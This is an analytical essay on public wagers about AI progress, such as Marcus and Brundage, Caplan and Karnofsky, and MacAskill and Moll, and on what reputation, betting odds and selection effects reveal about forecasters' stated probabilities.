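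One trader refused to bet on any of this because the result wouldn't settle the argument. DeBoer would win if growth were just below his limit, even though such growth would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI. He would lose if one small occupation collapsed, which could happen in an otherwise ordinary economy. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer said it was hard to choose limits that only AI could break. People had complained that 18% unemployment was absurdly high, but the rate had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

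*People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes Alexander's reply. He wrote that his median date for AGI was more like the early 2030s and that effects as large as those deBoer described might take a few more years. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer called this motte-and-bailey rhetoric, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and then retreats to a modest one when challenged. The two hadn't agreed on terms as of 18 February, and they don't seem to have done so since.

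Alexander's other statements mostly support his side. That same month he reported that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had pushed most of its dates back three to five years and now thought AGI most likely in the early 2030s. He also explained that people had misread the group because its scenarios show the single most likely course of events, which can come years before the median date. For example, its most likely date for AI that automates coding was 2027 or 2028, but its median was 2029 or 2030. DeBoer had apparently challenged Alexander on the scenario's dates rather than on Alexander's own median dates.

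In June, Alexander published his probabilities in *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He gave a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI arrived, and a 50% chance that it would be doing so in less than ten. Multiplying the two 25% figures gives roughly a 6% chance of early AGI followed by rapid adoption, and even that could come too late for a February 2029 deadline. He could have won deBoer's bet in less dramatic ways, such as through the occupational clause. But if the market's 39% estimate of his chances was right, he would have lost $1,100 on average by accepting.

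DeBoer had set his limits for a three-year bet, so extending it to 2036 would have helped Alexander more than deBoer's complaint suggests, and for a different reason. GDP would have to grow by 10.5% a year to exceed its limit of a 35% rise in three years, but by only about 3% a year to exceed it in ten. For the S&P 500, the equivalent rates are 48% and 12.5%. Alexander could therefore have won "the same bet for 2036" through an ordinary boom, without any help from AI. DeBoer had good reason to refuse it unless they also widened the limits, which neither of them seems to have suggested.

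Bad terms explain Alexander's refusal better than concern for his reputation does. He said publicly that he would bet, gave a date that fitted his views, and later published enough numbers for anyone to check. His record makes it less likely that he offered terms he expected to be rejected so that he could look brave without betting, or that he chose a 2036 deadline to put off any embarrassment for a decade. In June 2022 he bet that within three years AI would learn to combine several specified elements correctly in one image. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) explains that he claimed victory that September, but an independent judge decided that the pictures weren't good enough. Later attempts also failed, and he finally won in June 2025.

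So Alexander had already been publicly wrong about a bet and still offered to make another. Winning didn't end the argument. Alexander writes in *Open Thread 390* that Gary Marcus called his post about the victory a "straw man" that failed to engage fully with the case against current AI.

### Three bets that went ahead

#### Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do the tasks, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't.

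They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier offers but left out those that need a body, such as cooking, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Four are things an ordinary adult might do:

- follow a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write an accurate short biography or obituary
- learn a new video game within hours

Two need an expert:

- write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases
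- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code

The last four are at the limit of human ability:

- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- convert mathematical proofs into checkable form

Brundage wins only if AI fails at most two of the tasks. Even if it manages all of the first six and the proofs, it must still produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery, with little or no human help. AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 make the discovery look much less remote than it did when he signed. A panel of judges will decide the bet, which may take months.

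Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even at these odds. He therefore took the side that, under Harbaugh's model, is the most embarrassing to lose.

Marcus breaks even on his bet with Brundage if he has a 9% chance of winning, so careless readers might have concluded that he thought he would probably lose. He and Brundage later added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and "do not indicate a lack of confidence on Gary's part". The note is correct, since someone certain of winning would also accept such generous odds. It is also unusually direct evidence that a well-known bettor worries about what people will infer from a bet.

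The two men removed almost all of the financial stakes by promising to donate their full amounts whoever wins. The result will decide only who chooses the charities. Brundage will give away $20,000 either way, and he accepted the bet even though his main remaining risk is to his reputation.

A further note says that the bet doesn't reveal whether either man wants AGI. Brundage expects rapid progress but isn't sure it would be good, and thinks there should be "brakes". The note protects him from followers who might otherwise suspect him of hoping for the progress he predicts. Three months before making his own bet, Litt objected to the structure of the mathematical task in this one, so the two sides limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or within easy reach of them. AI must convert all 20 papers.

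#### Karnofsky and Caplan

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. He thinks AI may change the world economy dramatically, but he doesn't know whether for better or worse. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out a bet that covers both outcomes. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

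Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is about 17%. Output would have to grow by 7.2% a year for 20 years to quadruple by 2044. At 3% a year, it would rise by only about 80%. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

Caplan judges this bet, as he does his bet with Barnett. But the wording favors Karnofsky, because Caplan has to pay if he finds it merely plausible that output crossed one of the thresholds. He has also promised to count strange kinds of production that official statistics might leave out, such as autonomous AI systems building things in space for their own purposes.

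Besides paying, the loser must concede publicly within three months of a clear result. The two men evidently cared more about the record than about the money. If either dies or becomes incapacitated before the result is clear, nobody owes any money, but one of three named substitutes for Caplan will still declare an official winner.

#### MacAskill and Moll

The bet on US economic growth is the only one of the three that includes a large personal sum. Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. Moll proposed a bet in a post on X on 14 August 2026, MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and they agreed the next day.

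In between, Moll and MacAskill each posted a clause that closed a loophole. Moll's rules out a rebound from a recession, and MacAskill's counts only human beings in the population. Without MacAskill's clause, a boom caused by millions of AI workers might not have shown up as growth per person. Someone who worries about looking foolish should care about such clauses, because a technicality could otherwise make them lose publicly even though they were right about the economy.

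They also treated winnings differently. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* specifies that if MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. If Moll wins, he keeps the $10,000. MacAskill is a philosopher known for urging people to give to charity, and a bet in which he can lose money but not gain any should keep him from looking greedy. The bet is still open, and it could end early because MacAskill wins as soon as official figures show one qualifying quarter.

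### What separates the bets from the refusals

The table gives each bet's break-even probability for the side that expects AI, or the economy, to change dramatically. The first three figures assume equal stakes because the challengers didn't propose any other odds.

| Offer | Event | Deadline | Implied probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus to Musk, 2022 | AI passes three of five tests | 2029 | 50% | None |
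| Marcus to Musk, 2024 | AI surpasses the smartest humans | End of 2025 | 50% | None |
| deBoer to Alexander, 2026 | One of 17 economic conditions fails | February 2029 | 50% | Counter-offer for 2036 |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | 91% | Bet, still open |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | World output quadruples or halves | End of 2044 | 17% | Bet, still open |
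| MacAskill and Moll, 2026 | US growth of 15% in a year | End of 2033 | 20% | Bet, still open |

The three offers that failed were at even money, while the three bets that were made were at uneven odds. Six cases are few, but the pattern makes sense. Suppose Alexander thought there was a 30% chance that deBoer's conditions would fail, while deBoer thought there was a 2% chance. Alexander should refuse an even-money bet. But if he staked $1,000 against deBoer's $9,000, he would break even at 10%, so both men would expect to profit. If deBoer was as sure as he sounded, he had good reason to offer such odds. Alexander could also have asked for them, and it's a little surprising that he asked for a later date instead.

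This favours bad terms over reputation as an explanation of the failures, but only partly, because odds are negotiated and people who don't want to bet don't negotiate. Musk could have asked for different odds in 2024, when almost any would have been better for him. So the even odds may partly result from his silence.

Musk is also vastly better known than Marcus, and he had little to gain from beating him. In the three completed bets, however, each person was already well known to the audience that would hear about the result. MacAskill reaches more of the general public than Moll, who has more standing among economists. Caplan and Karnofsky both had large followings among people interested in forecasting and effective giving. This difference fits Caplan's remark that a victory over a famous opponent is worth more, and it is the best evidence in the record for the reputational explanation.

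But deBoer and Alexander were also close to equals, and they didn't reach an agreement. Manners may matter as much as fame. Marcus and Wadhwa wrote in Fortune that Musk should admit his claims were little more than hunches if he didn't believe them. Just before challenging Alexander, deBoer said that several kinds of "AI psychosis" were going around. The published terms of the three successful bets contain nothing like this, and Caplan thanked Karnofsky for trusting him to judge. People who respect each other are probably more likely to bet and less likely to gloat afterwards, so a loss should be easier to bear.

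The successful bettors softened a possible defeat in several ways, but they weren't all equally protected. Long odds give MacAskill and Karnofsky a good excuse if they lose, but make losing more embarrassing for Moll and Caplan, who are expected to win. A distant deadline helps Caplan more than Brundage, whose bet lasts three years. Betting for charity keeps Marcus, Brundage and MacAskill from looking greedy, but wouldn't make them look less wrong if they lost.

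Brundage, Moll and Caplan each took the confident side of a bet. If fear for their reputations dominated the decisions of the people challenged, that side should have been the hardest to fill. Brundage even chose a bet in which he could lose almost nothing but his reputation. The three may be unusually brave or unusually sure, and nobody knows how many equally well-known people privately turned down similar bets.

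None of the people who accepted runs a leading AI company. Musk, who founded one, is the only such executive among the six cases, and he never answered. The others may have received few serious offers. DeBoer's complaint in February was largely about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had predicted huge job losses within a few years. An 18% unemployment rate by 2029 would have been a much fairer test of Amodei's prediction than of Alexander's, but deBoer made his $5,000 offer to Alexander, a blogger.

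## Do the bets that get made come mostly from lesser-known people and contrarians?

Lesser-known people make most of the AI bets on two internet forums, but well-known people made most of the bets in some other collections. Nobody seems to have counted AI bettors by prominence. Bettors are often contrarians, which is easier to show but less informative, because a bet needs two people who disagree and one of them usually holds the less popular view.

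### A small count

Caplan (2016) lists his own bets with their terms and results. The first is $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president, and the next few are about politics and economics rather than AI. The forecasting site Metaculus has since written nine questions about his bets, collected in *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024). LessWrong's *Betting* tag has more than 90 posts, most of them about theory, and EA Forum's *Betting* tag has nine. None of these lists sorts bettors by fame.

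The table below includes every post on the two forums whose title announces or offers a particular bet on AI or its effects, and it counts a bet once even if it has two posts. For these bets, it lists the people who wrote the posts and any opponents they named in the titles. It also includes Caplan's bets with Yudkowsky, Barnett and Karnofsky, and the AI bet that *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) reported from the launch of Long Bets, a site for public bets with charitable stakes. Who counts as well known is a judgement call.

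| Source | Bets and offers | Well-known people | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and EA Forum | 7 | Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky | azsantosk, Barnett, Besiroglu, Greg Colbourn, Vasco Grilo, David Manheim, Remmelt |
| Caplan's bets | 3 | Caplan, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky | Barnett |
| Long Bets | 1 | Ray Kurzweil, Mitch Kapor | None |

Two of the nine people in the forum posts are well known, compared with five of the six in the other rows. The difference mostly reflects how people got onto each list. Anyone can post a bet on a forum, whereas Caplan prefers famous opponents. Wired presented the first Long Bets as the work of 17 of "the world's most wired minds", including Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google, who bet $1,000 that passengers would not routinely fly in pilotless airliners by 2030. These eleven bets can't show how often well-known people bet in general.

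AI researchers seem to bet very little, even when asked. In *Betting on bets* (2021), Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker looked back on three years of soliciting bets for a column in AI Magazine. Everyone liked the idea, but the column had published only three full bets, all obtained by "in-person arm twisting", and one of the bettors was a columnist. They suggested that the 50% chance of public "shaming" might put people off. They also blamed a lack of time and academic credit, and the difficulty of finding real disagreements.

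This supports the idea that researchers fear losing, but it is the columnists' guess about researchers in general, not famous ones in particular. The column also offered ten predictions by Eric Horvitz, a prominent Microsoft scientist, as bets, but no bets resulted because nobody challenged them.

### People looking for opponents

Vasco Grilo, an EA Forum user who donates mainly to animal welfare, has repeatedly offered to bet up to $10,000 against rapid AI progress. In January 2025, in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, he proposed an even-money bet that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028. He messaged prominent people about such bets without success.

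Grilo thinks people probably refuse because they don't really expect AI to advance so fast. This is hard to tell from his terms, because anyone who put the chance below 50% should have refused, and the AI had to match the best humans at every task, including professional sport. He was open to a later date, but readers had other objections. One raised the familiar problem that a catastrophe would make the winnings useless. Another thought $10,000 would do more good as a donation, and that anyone betting to send a signal should find a more prominent opponent than Grilo.

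That May, Grilo made a bet with David Manheim, a superforecaster (a title for people with exceptional results in forecasting tournaments). *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) gives the terms. If US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause Grilo chooses. Manheim breaks even on average if his chance of winning is one in three. He expected AI to displace some workers, but he was also pessimistic about US economic policy, so the bet is only partly about AI.

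Manheim wrote that he thought the odds were close to fair, and that he was betting mostly to have his views "clearly on the record". Another forum user, Dan Keys, objected that people who see betting as a virtue are too eager to accept odds that give them no advantage. He thought others learn more from bets when both sides expect a good profit.

Grilo also tried to bet with Thomas Kwa, who agreed with him about 2027 but thought 2029 might be different. Kwa turned down a bet on unemployment in 2029 because he had no strong view, but he gave more than a 25% chance that world energy use would grow by over 25% in a single year before 2035. Grilo suggested $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, which breaks even at 25%. Kwa thought the bet favoured him but still declined. He expected financial markets to offer better odds on something so unlikely, and said a few hundred dollars was enough to get a good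 forum discussion. He recommended Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, to whom Grilo then offered the same terms.

Kwa is not a celebrity, and none of his reasons has much to do with reputation. If Grilo has trouble getting people like Kwa to bet, his failure with prominent people is weak evidence that their fame stopped them.

Remmelt also had to search for an opponent. In April 2025 he asked on LessWrong who would bet against an AI market crash at 7 to 1. By early May he had settled for 5 to 1, which is how he came to risk $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000. Remmelt and Marcus agreed that a crash would mean at least two of the following:

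- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia, which makes AI chips, takes in less than $8.5 billion from data centres in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt found these criteria rather indirect, because he expected investors to pull out before revenues collapsed, but he accepted them in exchange for long odds. He gave himself about a 25% chance of winning. Marcus gave him about 4%, mostly because fraud or internal turmoil might bring down one of the companies.

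Whether these people are contrarians depends on the group they are compared with. Many people on the EA Forum expect AI to transform the economy soon, so Grilo is in a minority there, but hardly anyone elsewhere would be surprised by a forecast that unemployment will stay below 8%. Remmelt's view is unusual in more places, though he and Marcus both think AI will develop more gradually than forecasts of AGI by 2027 suggest.

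### Three ways bettors select themselves

Even if nobody were afraid of losing, lesser-known people and people with unusual views might still make more bets than others.

People who know they are better than their audience thinks can expect to gain from a test of their ability. Nathan Helm-Burger, one of the two people who bet against Barnett and Besiroglu, may be an example. He had left a well-paid job in machine learning to do AI safety research. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, he responded to a podcast in which the analyst Samo Burja said he would bet that AGI was more than five years away. Helm-Burger offered $1,000 against $100 that it would arrive sooner, partly because he thought AI researchers had yet to make full use of findings from neuroscience. Winning would have drawn attention to his reasoning. But people who overrate themselves also believe that their audience underrates them, so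 betting should attract overconfident people as well as talented ones, and it takes many results to tell them apart.

Long shots suit people with unusual views, because losing one does little damage to their reputation. Remmelt told everyone that he would probably lose, so a loss would hardly count against his judgement. This protection depends more on which side of the bet a person takes than on whether they are famous, and it can't explain why anyone takes the side expected to win. Helm-Burger, for example, needed a 91% chance of winning to break even on his offer to Burja, and Caplan and Grilo usually bet that nothing dramatic will happen.

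Challengers can also get publicity from an offer that nobody accepts, as Gary Marcus did when Musk ignored him. When Scott Alexander published his AI probabilities in June 2026, a reader replied that if he really gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, he should be willing to risk $1,000 to win $3,000. The reader wanted to bet on whether employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of that year. Another reader was willing to risk $1,000 to win $1 by betting that AI wouldn't replace 90% of knowledge workers by 2027.

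But Alexander's 25% covered only what AI would be able to do. At the 6% chance his figures implied for early AGI and rapid adoption together, he would lose about $760 on average by accepting the first offer. The reader got the attention of Alexander's audience whether or not Alexander accepted, and risked nothing if he ignored the offer. Well-known people already have an audience, so they have less reason to issue challenges even if they don't mind losing.

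### Does a frequent bettor risk anything?

Some of Caplan's readers think he has nothing to lose. John S, who said that Caplan would get credit for bravery after a loss, called this "freerolling", a poker term for being able to win but not lose. Another reader, SMack, complained at Econlib that the stakes were small, describing a $100 bet over five years as risking "one family dinner every half-decade".

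John S also thought that Caplan had protected himself from humiliation with a pledge. In Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), Caplan promises to pay promptly when he loses and never to protest that he was "really right". He also promises not to shame his opponent when he wins, because "a betting loser has far more honor" than people who merely talk.

The oath doesn't stop spectators from mocking the loser. Later that year the economist Bob Murphy lost an inflation bet to another economist, David Henderson. Caplan wrote at Econlib (2012) that Henderson had behaved like a gentleman but that others were "cackling with glee". Caplan called this deplorable, since Murphy had risked his money and reputation while many other people who claimed to know future inflation had risked neither. He also praised Murphy for conceding without excuses. Murphy did get some credit for courage, but it came from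 an advocate of betting and didn't prevent the ridicule.

Losing a bet would be harmless only if the bettor got substantial credit for courage. In the earlier example, losing lowered a reputation of 0.9 by 0.08 and a reputation of 0.5 by 0.17, so the lesser-known person would need about twice as much credit to make up for it.

Another reader, Adriana, asked why more people don't bet if the amounts are so trivial. This may be because only some audiences admire bettors. Caplan's readers know that he values betting, so they may forgive a loss or even respect him for it. A celebrity with a general audience might be embarrassed by a loss and get no credit for having bet. The criticism may well be right about Caplan, but that doesn't mean other well-known people could bet as safely.

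### Communities where betting is normal

Forum users may bet because people around them do. The introduction to LessWrong's betting tag calls it "rationally virtuous" to bet on one's beliefs and says the site has a culture of doing so. This would explain why the same few communities keep producing bets, even if famous and obscure people are equally willing to bet. If AI researchers have no such custom, it would also explain why AI Magazine's columnists had so much trouble.

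Physicists do have a custom of betting, and some of the most famous among them have taken part. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Long Bets, describes in the issue of Wired that introduced the site how Richard Feynman lost a bet at 50 to 1 on whether subatomic reactions preserve left-right symmetry. Hawking bet against colleagues for decades. Theorists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center recorded about 60 bets in a notebook, including one for dinner at an Indian restaurant. Fame evidently doesn't stop people from betting where their colleagues think it normal. But the stakes were mostly tokens, and a well-known AI forecaster can't count on an audience like theirs, which was mostly other physicists who could tell a reasonable bet from a foolish one.

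People can also keep betting as they become better known. According to a blogger's *A list of all my bets*, Miles Brundage bet $100 in 2017 that a bot would beat professional players of the video game StarCraft in 2018. The result was unclear, because DeepMind's program won but may have had an unfair advantage in speed. Brundage later became a senior adviser at OpenAI, and seven years after the StarCraft bet he was still willing to bet, this time against Gary Marcus.

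Comparing famous and obscure members of the same community would help. Christiano and Yudkowsky are among the best-known people on LessWrong, and both have bet on AI. That fits the cultural explanation better than the reputational one, but two cases are too few to tell whether the site's well-known users bet more or less often than its other users.

### What selection does to an average

Suppose 50 well-known people and 50 lesser-known people each estimate the probability of some event, such as AGI by 2030. The well-known people average 50% and the lesser-known people 20%, so the whole group averages 35%. Then 2 of the well-known people and 10 of the lesser-known people bet. If the bettors are typical of their groups, their average is:

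(2 × 50% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 12 = 25%

An observer who treats the bettors as a sample of the whole group will therefore estimate its average view 10 percentage points too low, because lesser-known people are five times as likely to bet and also have different views. If the two groups bet equally often, or had the same average view, there would be no error. If their views were reversed, so that the well-known people averaged 20% and the others 50%, the bettors would average 45%, which is 10 points too high. The observer therefore needs to know what the people who don't bet think, as well as how rarely well-known people bet.

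An observer who knew how often each group bets could correct the average by counting each well-known bettor as 25 people and each lesser-known bettor as 5, which brings it back to 35%. But half of the result would then depend on the two well-known bettors. If they happened to average 30%, the corrected figure would be 25%, no better than the uncorrected one. The correction also requires betting rates that nobody knows for AI.

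### Why the odds are not a survey

The example assumes that the observer can see each bettor's own probability. Usually only the odds are public, and they depend partly on bargaining. The odds in the AI crash bet imply a probability of 16.67%, but Remmelt's own estimate was about 25% and Marcus's about 4%. Any odds that implied a probability between those two would have let both expect a profit. At the odds they chose, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 on average and Marcus $3,800. The 7 to 1 odds Remmelt first asked for would have implied a probability of 12.5%, without any change in either man's opinion.

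The rules of a bet sometimes fix its odds. Long Bets allowed only even money, so Kurzweil and Kapor each put up $10,000 on whether a computer would pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029. Those odds implied a 50% probability, whatever either of them believed. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

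People may also accept odds worse than their own estimate because the money would be more useful to them if they won. Manheim and Remmelt described their bets partly as hedges. Manheim expects money to be worth more to him in a recession, and Remmelt wants to fund organisers who would resist weakened AI companies after a crash.

Bettors also choose their opponents. At Econlib, Sumner wrote that many of Caplan's bets were lopsided and that the people he bet against often held foolish positions. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern suggests that donors look for hopeless predictions on Long Bets, such as one from 2007 that Turkey would join the European Union, and bet against them to double their donation. The odds in such bets show something about the most overconfident people a bettor could find, but very little about what most people think.

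A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment, difficulty of using bets*, adds that we hear about only some bets. We are especially unlikely to hear from people with moderate views, because they have little reason to bet. Someone who gives explosive US growth a 20% chance, for example, can't expect to make money on either side of the bet between MacAskill and Moll.

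## Do famous people's probabilities therefore go untested?

Bets test very few of the probabilities that famous people state about AI, but more of their forecasts are checked in other ways than the reputational argument would lead one to expect. Anyone can check a clear forecast once its date arrives, even if nobody bet on it. The statements that go unchecked are mostly probabilities rather than flat predictions, especially probabilities of human extinction.

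A forecast can be untested because nobody has bet on it, nobody has checked it in any way, or its date hasn't come. MacAskill has bet on explosive growth, but whether he was right may not be clear until early 2034. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky put no money on their 2022 forecasts about AI and mathematics, but events in 2025 settled them.

### What famous people actually say

Some forecasts have a date and criteria that a stranger could apply. MacAskill specified a data series and a threshold for his. *AI 2027* included dozens of statements about the near future, some of them numerical, such as a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

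Other predictions have a date but vague terms. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but its author had to work out more precise terms before anyone could call the forecast true or false. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* turns Marcus's forecasts for 2029 into questions for traders. It should be fairly easy to check whether driverless taxis run in fewer than half of the world's cities of over 100,000 people, but whether language models still make "stupid errors" is a matter of opinion. The person who set up the market has promised not to bet on it, because he expects to settle the unclear questions by some kind of general consensus.

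In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI think it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's post had more than 110 million views when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) appeared, so Hubinger's number probably reached more people than any AI bet has. The next day Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton thought 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

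Hubinger's forecast is clearer than most because it has a deadline and nobody would dispute whether it had come true. But "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and at 11% he should still expect people to be alive in 2036.

### Why extinction estimates are hard to bet on

Even if Hubinger didn't care about his reputation, he would have no reason to make an ordinary bet on extinction, because he couldn't collect if he won. The same is true of an obscure person with his view, so a refusal to bet on extinction isn't evidence that fame deters anyone.

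Reputation makes the bet even less attractive to the pessimist. In the earlier model, rises and falls in reputation averaged out to zero because the audience might see either. But if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to credit the pessimist for being right, so people can only ever see the pessimist lose.

That loss should do very little damage. If people survive the decade, the evidence favours someone who said 1% over someone who said 10% by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It would take about 32 such decades to reach 20 to 1. However, a less careful audience may just remember that somebody predicted doom and it didn't come.

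Survival is a much better test of people who are nearly certain of doom. Yudkowsky has argued that, without breakthroughs in safety, everyone will die soon after someone creates AI smarter than humans. In Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders gave a 46% chance that he would admit to being wrong if AI systems earned a larger share of world output than human workers and some people were still alive two years later. Suppose someone had put the chance of extinction in those circumstances at 95% and a rival had put it at 10%. Survival would favour the rival's estimate by 0.90 to 0.05, or 18 to 1. Moderate estimates like Hubinger's are therefore the hardest to test.

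### Bets paid in advance

The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. The pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe, and repays a larger sum if the world survives. Caplan has made two such bets, with Yudkowsky in 2017 and in 2026 with Greg Colbourn, an investor who funds efforts to stop AI development. Colbourn had already made a much larger one with Vasco Grilo in 2024.

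| Bet | Paid in advance | Repaid if people survive, before inflation | Deadline | Equivalent interest rate, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | Start of 2030 | 5.5% a year |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | About 21% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Start of 2030 | About 19% a year or more |

All three bets are also loans, in which the pessimist gets one unit now and pays back two if people survive. Those terms imply a 50% chance of extinction, the break-even point, only if money is equally useful now and later, and the last column shows why that is a bad assumption.

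In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan says he thinks of the 2017 bet mainly as one that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which he could have doubled his $100 by 2030 without Yudkowsky. He would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended. The terms also favour him, because he wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken control of everything else. Someone who mostly fears that AI will seize power, but expects it to leave survivors, should have turned down Yudkowsky's side of the bet.

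Grilo calculated that he needed a 60% chance of being repaid to break even. Colbourn would repay double, and Grilo expected his investments to grow otherwise by about 5% a year after inflation, or 20% over the life of the bet. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, but someone who put it at 35% over the whole period, and trusted Colbourn to pay, could also have taken his side of the bet.

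Colbourn's side of the bet is just as hard to interpret. He thought AGI was at most five years away and put the chance that it would lead to doom at about 90%. His median date for extinction was a little after the deadline, so he expected to lose slightly on the money alone. But Grilo's €10,000 went directly to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and Colbourn thought it would do far more good there in 2024 than almost twice as much would at the end of 2027. That would have been a reason to accept even if he was sure to survive and repay.

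Critics told Colbourn that he should have borrowed the money instead. He already had a loan backed by cryptocurrency at about 10% interest. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €14,200 by the deadline, much less than he had promised Grilo, and he wouldn't have to repay a lender if the world ended either. The loan is therefore cheaper at any probability of doom. Colbourn answered that a bank had refused him a mortgage because he had no steady income, and that a crypto lender could demand its money back if prices fell. He also said that a large part of the point was publicity. He wanted to back his view with money, preferably against someone who thought the danger was nonsense. Caplan, who "scoffs" at AI extinction, was closer to what he wanted than Grilo's fellow forum users, many of whom worry about AI too.

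The critics' objection applies to every bet of this kind. Suppose both people can borrow and invest at 5% after inflation, and the bet lasts ten years. The optimist could turn $100 into $163 by investing it, so they want at least $163 back. The pessimist could borrow $100 from a bank and owe $163, so they won't promise more than that. No terms leave both better off, however much they disagree about extinction. Such a bet makes financial sense only if the pessimist's borrowing rate is higher than the optimist's rate of return. Otherwise, at least one of them must be betting for attention or for fun.

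Caplan also says he has never met an AI doomer who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. That expectation is too strong for someone like Hubinger. A 10% risk over ten years is roughly 1% a year, so it should make a person about as keen to borrow as a one-point cut in interest rates would. A person who thinks the world might be saved may also prefer working on that to a spending spree. Caplan's remark applies better to people who are almost sure the end will come within a few years.

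### How little one outcome reveals

Even when a forecast concerns something ordinary, a single result is often very weak evidence about the forecaster. Suppose one famous person gives an event a 25% chance, another gives it 2%, and it doesn't happen, as both expected. The first gave that outcome a probability of 75% and the second gave it 98%, so the evidence favours the second by 98 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. An observer who had trusted them equally should now be 57% confident in the second. It would take about 12 questions like this, all with the same result, to reach 20 to 1.

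If the event happens, that single outcome favours the person who said 25% over the person who said 2% by 12.5 to 1. A bet on an unlikely event is therefore usually a weak test, but it is a strong one in the rare cases when the event happens.

The 12 questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI rarely are. One unexpectedly good model can beat a benchmark, raise its maker's revenue and speed up research in the same few months. Someone who predicts all three correctly may have been right only about how good the model would be.

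With a longer list of forecasts, an observer can calculate a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 25% scores 0.75², or 0.5625, when the event happens and 0.25², or 0.0625, when it doesn't. Someone who says 2% scores 0.9604 or 0.0004. If each of them gives the same answer to 20 questions, their averages are:

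| Events that happen | Always says 25% | Always says 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.063 | 0.0004 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.113 | 0.096 |
| 3 of 20 | 0.138 | 0.144 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.188 | 0.240 |

If a third event happens, the ranking reverses. The scores are equal when 13.5% of the events happen, halfway between 2% and 25%.

The choice of score can also matter when two forecasters are close. If two of the 20 events happen, the person who always says 2% has the better Brier score. But multiplying the likelihoods, as in the earlier example, favours the other person by about 1.3 to 1, because that method penalises the two misses at 2% more heavily than the Brier score does. Twenty questions are still too few to separate these two people reliably, and most famous people have never put probabilities on 20 checkable questions about AI.

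### The olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano both recorded probabilities on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano, a safety researcher who wrote an influential 2016 paper with Dario Amodei, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They chose the question after a long exchange in 2021, because it was surprisingly hard to find a disagreement that would be settled before AI transformed or ended the world.

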